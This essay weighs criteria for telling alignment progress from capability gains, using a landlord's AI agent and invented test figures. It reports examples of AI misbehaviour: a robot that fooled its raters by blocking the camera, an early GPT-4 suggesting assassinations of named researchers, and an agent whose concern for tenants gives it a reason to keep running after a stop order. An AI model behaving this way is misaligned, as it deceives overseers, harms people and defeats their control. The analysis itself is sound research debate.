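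*A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (2023) includes a questionnaire about its own effects on the balance between safety and capabilities. One question is whether the work advances any of a long list of general goals, which includes "executing clear instructions" and "helpfulness" alongside planning and recursive self-improvement. Anyone who improves instruction following would have to answer yes. That answer is useful to disclose, but it doesn't show whether the work did more good than harm. That depends on the work's other effects, and people have proposed several ways to judge them.

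### Worst cases and understanding

A 2024 proposal on the AI safety forums starts from the idea that alignment and capability are properties of AI systems, and that sorting research into the same two categories causes problems. The effects of research are hard to predict. Darwin's study of barnacles and finches, for example, led to principles that apply to all life. Researchers also disagree about which effects are good, and someone who thinks alignment is extremely difficult will regard most current work as useless or harmful. Most machine learning research improves performance on narrow tasks, so it matters little either way.

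The proposal therefore has two criteria for judging research, which together form a grid. The first is how much the research focuses on the worst things a system might do instead of its average performance. The worst behaviour may be very rare and occur mainly when a system expects nobody to notice, so work on averages can easily miss it. The second is how much the research explains what happens inside a model instead of just describing its behaviour. When a system behaves consistently across many tasks, it is hard to predict what it will do next without knowing how it works.

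| | Average case | In between | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Making models larger | RLHF | Resistance to hostile inputs |
| Study of behaviour | How training methods work | Scalable oversight | AI control |
| Study of cognition | Concept-based interpretability | Mechanistic interpretability | Agent foundations |

Scalable oversight helps people supervise AI on work they can't easily check. AI control limits the damage a system can do even if it is trying to cause harm. Mechanistic interpretability reconstructs the algorithms inside a trained model. Agent foundations is the mathematical theory of agents. Under the proposal, "capabilities research" would refer only to work near the top left corner, and "alignment research" only to work near the bottom right.

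The grid classifies work by its type, not its results, so a brilliant theory of agents and a worthless one occupy the same cell. Work near the alignment corner can also advance capabilities. Guest and colleagues mention a model design for handling longer texts whose inventors said it "would not have been possible" without ideas from mechanistic interpretability. They doubt that such accidental contributions to capabilities matter much, because so many people are already trying to advance them on purpose.

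One commenter defined alignment research by motive, as work whose main goal is to make AI systems aligned. The commenter wanted people who design training runs to start asking whether the resulting system would be aligned. The commenter also argued that motives are easier to judge than long-term effects because people usually state them.

The proposal's author replied that the commenter's definition would exclude the work of someone who just wants to understand how neural networks work, even though the findings may help alignment. It would include the work of a team that trains a more powerful model in order to study its alignment. Readers would also have to investigate a paper's author before classifying it, and grants would go to people who professed the right beliefs. The commenter agreed that funders should judge a grant proposal by how useful it seems, and had meant the definition as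 advice to researchers. Another participant would still rather hire people who care about making AI go well, because they try to make their work useful.

Knowing people's motives may help predict who will do useful work, but it can't show whether a finished result is progress. A training method has the same effect on a model whether its inventor wanted to prevent a disaster or sell subscriptions.

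### Separate effects on separate risks

Another answer from the forums is to judge each result by its effects on each risk and benefit, and to call it safety research if it is better for humanity than most other work. For example, scalable oversight gives AI systems more accurate feedback, so they are less likely to learn goals that conflict with people's. It also makes them easier to sell, which may bring misuse and arms races sooner. This approach can take any effect into account, but two people could agree on every effect of scalable oversight and still disagree about whether to pursue it, because one worries more about takeover and the other about misuse.

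Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung offer the simpler rule of looking for methods that reduce takeover risk without increasing misuse risk. Their candidates include goals with built-in limits and alignment targets that cover everyone with a moral claim. They also favour research on robustness, which keeps a system's behaviour stable under unusual or hostile inputs. Robustness could block jailbreaks without giving anyone a new way to steer the system. But a perfectly robust system would be impossible to redirect, so any mistake in its original goals would be permanent.

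The broader programme, which they call "worst-case AI safety", would look for ways to prevent a takeover without giving anyone fine-grained control over what a system does. They also want every technical alignment paper to include a short assessment of whether irresponsible or malicious people could misuse its method.

One of Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's candidates, building systems that rely on habits instead of plans, may fail the test. They note that such a system could not deliberately resist misuse, so takeover risk might fall while misuse risk rose. The test would also exclude some worthwhile tradeoffs. In the earlier danger model, for instance, better control could raise misuse risk a little while cutting takeover risk by much more. They accept that methods like that may still be worth using.

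### Who would do the work anyway

Guest and colleagues wrote for governments, international organizations and charitable foundations that want to fund work on alignment, which here means that a system acts as its developer intended. They recommend prioritizing work with the highest ratio of risk reduction to added usefulness, mainly because companies already have strong reasons to make AI useful. Companies have weaker reasons to reduce large-scale risks, because rivals may overtake a company that spends heavily on safety, progress is hard to measure, and much of the damage from a catastrophe would fall on other people.

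Their examples of work with a high ratio include training systems to avoid gaining more power than they need, and building small models with dangerous faults for researchers to study. Some of their reviewers disagreed with the examples, which suggests that funders would also struggle to apply the rule.

The ratio of risk reduction to added usefulness can also mislead. Suppose a large project reduces risk by 10 units and adds 5 units of usefulness, while a small one reduces risk by 0.1 and adds 0.01. The small project has the higher ratio, 10 compared with 2, but the large one reduces total risk more unless each unit of usefulness creates almost two units of new risk. Funding the small project makes sense if a company would have paid for the large one anyway.

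Alignment work can also backfire by pushing a system into what Guest and colleagues call a "dangerous valley", where it is safe enough for its developer to gain from releasing it but not safe enough for society to gain. Suppose a release would bring the developer \$10 billion and society \$20 billion, while a catastrophe would cost the developer \$100 billion and society \$1 trillion. The developer expects to gain from a release if the chance of catastrophe is below 10%, but society does only if it is below 2%. At 15%, the developer doesn't release the system. If alignment work cuts the chance to 5%, the developer releases it, and society's expected loss is \$30 billion. If the work cuts the chance to 1%, society would expect to gain \$10 billion.

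Alignment work may also create a false sense of security. Guest and colleagues think it may have been good that Microsoft didn't use existing methods to make its Sydney chatbot behave. The chatbot did little harm and made many people aware of the problem, and methods that worked on Sydney might not have worked on more powerful successors.

Nielsen proposes a different test for people choosing what to work on, which is whether their work makes AI companies more central and powerful or builds capacity elsewhere in society, especially for governance and defence. He thinks an additional person nearly always contributes more by building capacity outside the companies, because the market will pay for the work that strengthens them.

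Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, explains when markets can be relied on to supply safety. The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, never recovered commercially from three crashes in its first year, and other manufacturers quickly learned to build safer aircraft. The market worked in this case because the danger was obvious and fell on the customers. Markets do much worse when harm falls on outsiders, takes a long time to appear or is hard to measure.

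The same essay shows how hard it can be to tell which work makes the world safer. A missile shield looks defensive, but it could tempt its owner to strike first. Nielsen recommends repeated, independent assessments of such technologies. Applying his own test also requires such assessments. For instance, publishing a model's parameters takes power away from AI companies but lets anyone remove the model's refusals.

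Work can be progress even if someone else would have done it anyway, though that possibility matters to funders and researchers. If a drug company was about to develop a vaccine anyway, a charity that pays for the same vaccine may have wasted its money, but the vaccine still protects people.

### Three imagined results

Suppose a landlord uses an AI agent to manage a block of flats, and researchers develop three training methods for it. The first makes the agent better at following the landlord's instructions, such as answering every letter by Friday. The second makes it stop whenever an authorized person tells it to. The third makes it weigh the interests of people other than its user, so it would warn the tenants about a gas leak even if the landlord wanted to keep the leak quiet.

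| Criterion | Following instructions | Accepting shutdown | Weighing others' interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst cases and understanding | Poor: improves average performance | Good on worst cases, but explains little | Depends on the cases it targets, and explains little |
| Less takeover risk without more misuse risk (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung) | Poor: also helps users with bad aims | Good, if it only lets people stop the agent | Good, unless someone retrains the agent |
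| Risk reduction relative to usefulness (Guest and colleagues) | Poor: companies already pay for it | Good: adds little usefulness | Good: some users will find the agent less useful |
| Capacity outside AI companies (Nielsen) | Poor: makes a company's product more attractive | Poor, unless outsiders such as regulators can also stop the agent | Mixed: tenants gain protection, but the company decides whose interests count |
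| Separate effects | Fewer misunderstandings, more misuse, faster development | Less takeover risk, possibly wider use | Less misuse, but less control for users |

Instruction following does badly on four of the criteria, for different reasons, none of which shows that it isn't progress. Better instruction following would prevent real harm, such as when an agent misreads a letter and turns off the heating in the wrong flat. The strongest objection to counting it as progress is misuse. Guest and colleagues cite an early version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to be helpful but not yet to refuse harmful requests. When a tester posed as an anti-AI radical, the model suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named them.

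The sharpest disagreement is about shutdown. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's rule favours it because a person who can only stop an agent can't use it to carry out a plan, while Nielsen's test counts against it because a company can sell more agents if they reliably stop. The disagreement is partly about takeover risk. If that risk is high, it may be worth making a few companies somewhat stronger to get agents that stop.

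The verdict on shutdown training also depends on what the training does. If it also makes the agent accept new goals, it adds to misuse risk, which counts against the method under Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's rule. Even an agent that only stops could help a dictator, who might not dare to use a powerful system without an off switch.

Training the agent to weigh others' interests is progress by some criteria and not by others, depending on whose control they count. The landlord loses some control but the developer may gain some, so by Guest and colleagues' definition the agent may become more aligned even as it does less of what its user wants. The method could also conflict with shutdown training, and researchers would miss the conflict if they tested the two methods separately. If the agent controls the heating in January and receives an order to stop, its concern for the tenants gives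 it a reason to keep running.

### A measurement

A claim of progress needs evidence of what a method did to a particular system, with competence held fixed. The changed-goal test described earlier can check for this. If the new version does better than the old one when both always try, the method has also raised competence, and the tester needs a fairer comparison, such as giving the new version less time to reason until the two match. But shorter reasoning can itself make a model follow instructions better, so the tester would also have to reduce the old version's reasoning time and measure the effect of that alone.

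With competence matched, the tester reports four changes:

- the share of ordinary tasks that the system completes as its user intended;
- the number of severe failures per million tasks that nobody stops in time;
- the share of tasks in which the system harms third parties although its user meant no harm;
- the share of harmful orders that it obeys.

The last measure depends on who gives the orders. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung recommend that safety tests routinely cover misuse by a system's designers and by people who have stolen its parameters, as well as by users. The table gives invented results for the landlord's agent, with separate figures for a user and for a thief who can retrain the agent.

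| | Before | Following instructions | Accepting shutdown | Weighing others' interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended tasks done | 70% | 85% | 70% | 67% |
| Severe failures per million tasks | 100 | 90 | 20 | 100 |
| Tasks that harm third parties | 4% | 4% | 4% | 1% |
| Harmful orders obeyed (user) | 30% | 45% | 30% | 8% |
| Harmful orders obeyed (thief) | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |

Neither shutdown training nor the method that makes the agent weigh others' interests protects anyone from the thief. Shutdown training improves one measure and worsens none, so on these figures it is progress however the measures are weighted. With the other method, the agent completes three fewer of the user's tasks in every hundred, and a tester has to decide whether the added protection is worth that.

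The value of the gain in instruction following depends on who uses the agent. The new version obeys about 15 more harmful orders per million orders if one in 10,000 is harmful, and about 1,500 more if one in 100 is. A company that vets its customers could reasonably call the method progress, while one that sells to anybody might not. A different method that raised the figure for intended tasks from 70% to 85% and lowered all the others would be both a gain in user capability and alignment progress, which the exclusivity premise rules out.

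Some of these changes would be hard to detect. Even with a million tasks for each version, chance would typically move a count of 100 failures up or down by about ten, so the tester couldn't distinguish 100 from 90. Failures can also look like successes. Guest and colleagues describe a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, which fooled the people rating it. So the tester has to check what the agent did as well as what its user saw.

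The tester should report the failure rates as well as the changes in them because of the dangerous valley. A fall from 100 severe failures per million tasks to 20 is a large improvement, but the company may respond by letting the agent manage a hospital, where each failure could do far more damage. Nielsen argues that safety belongs to a system in a particular environment, much as fire safety depends on buildings as well as matches. If the tester measured the failure rate in a block of flats, they would have to measure it again in the hospital.
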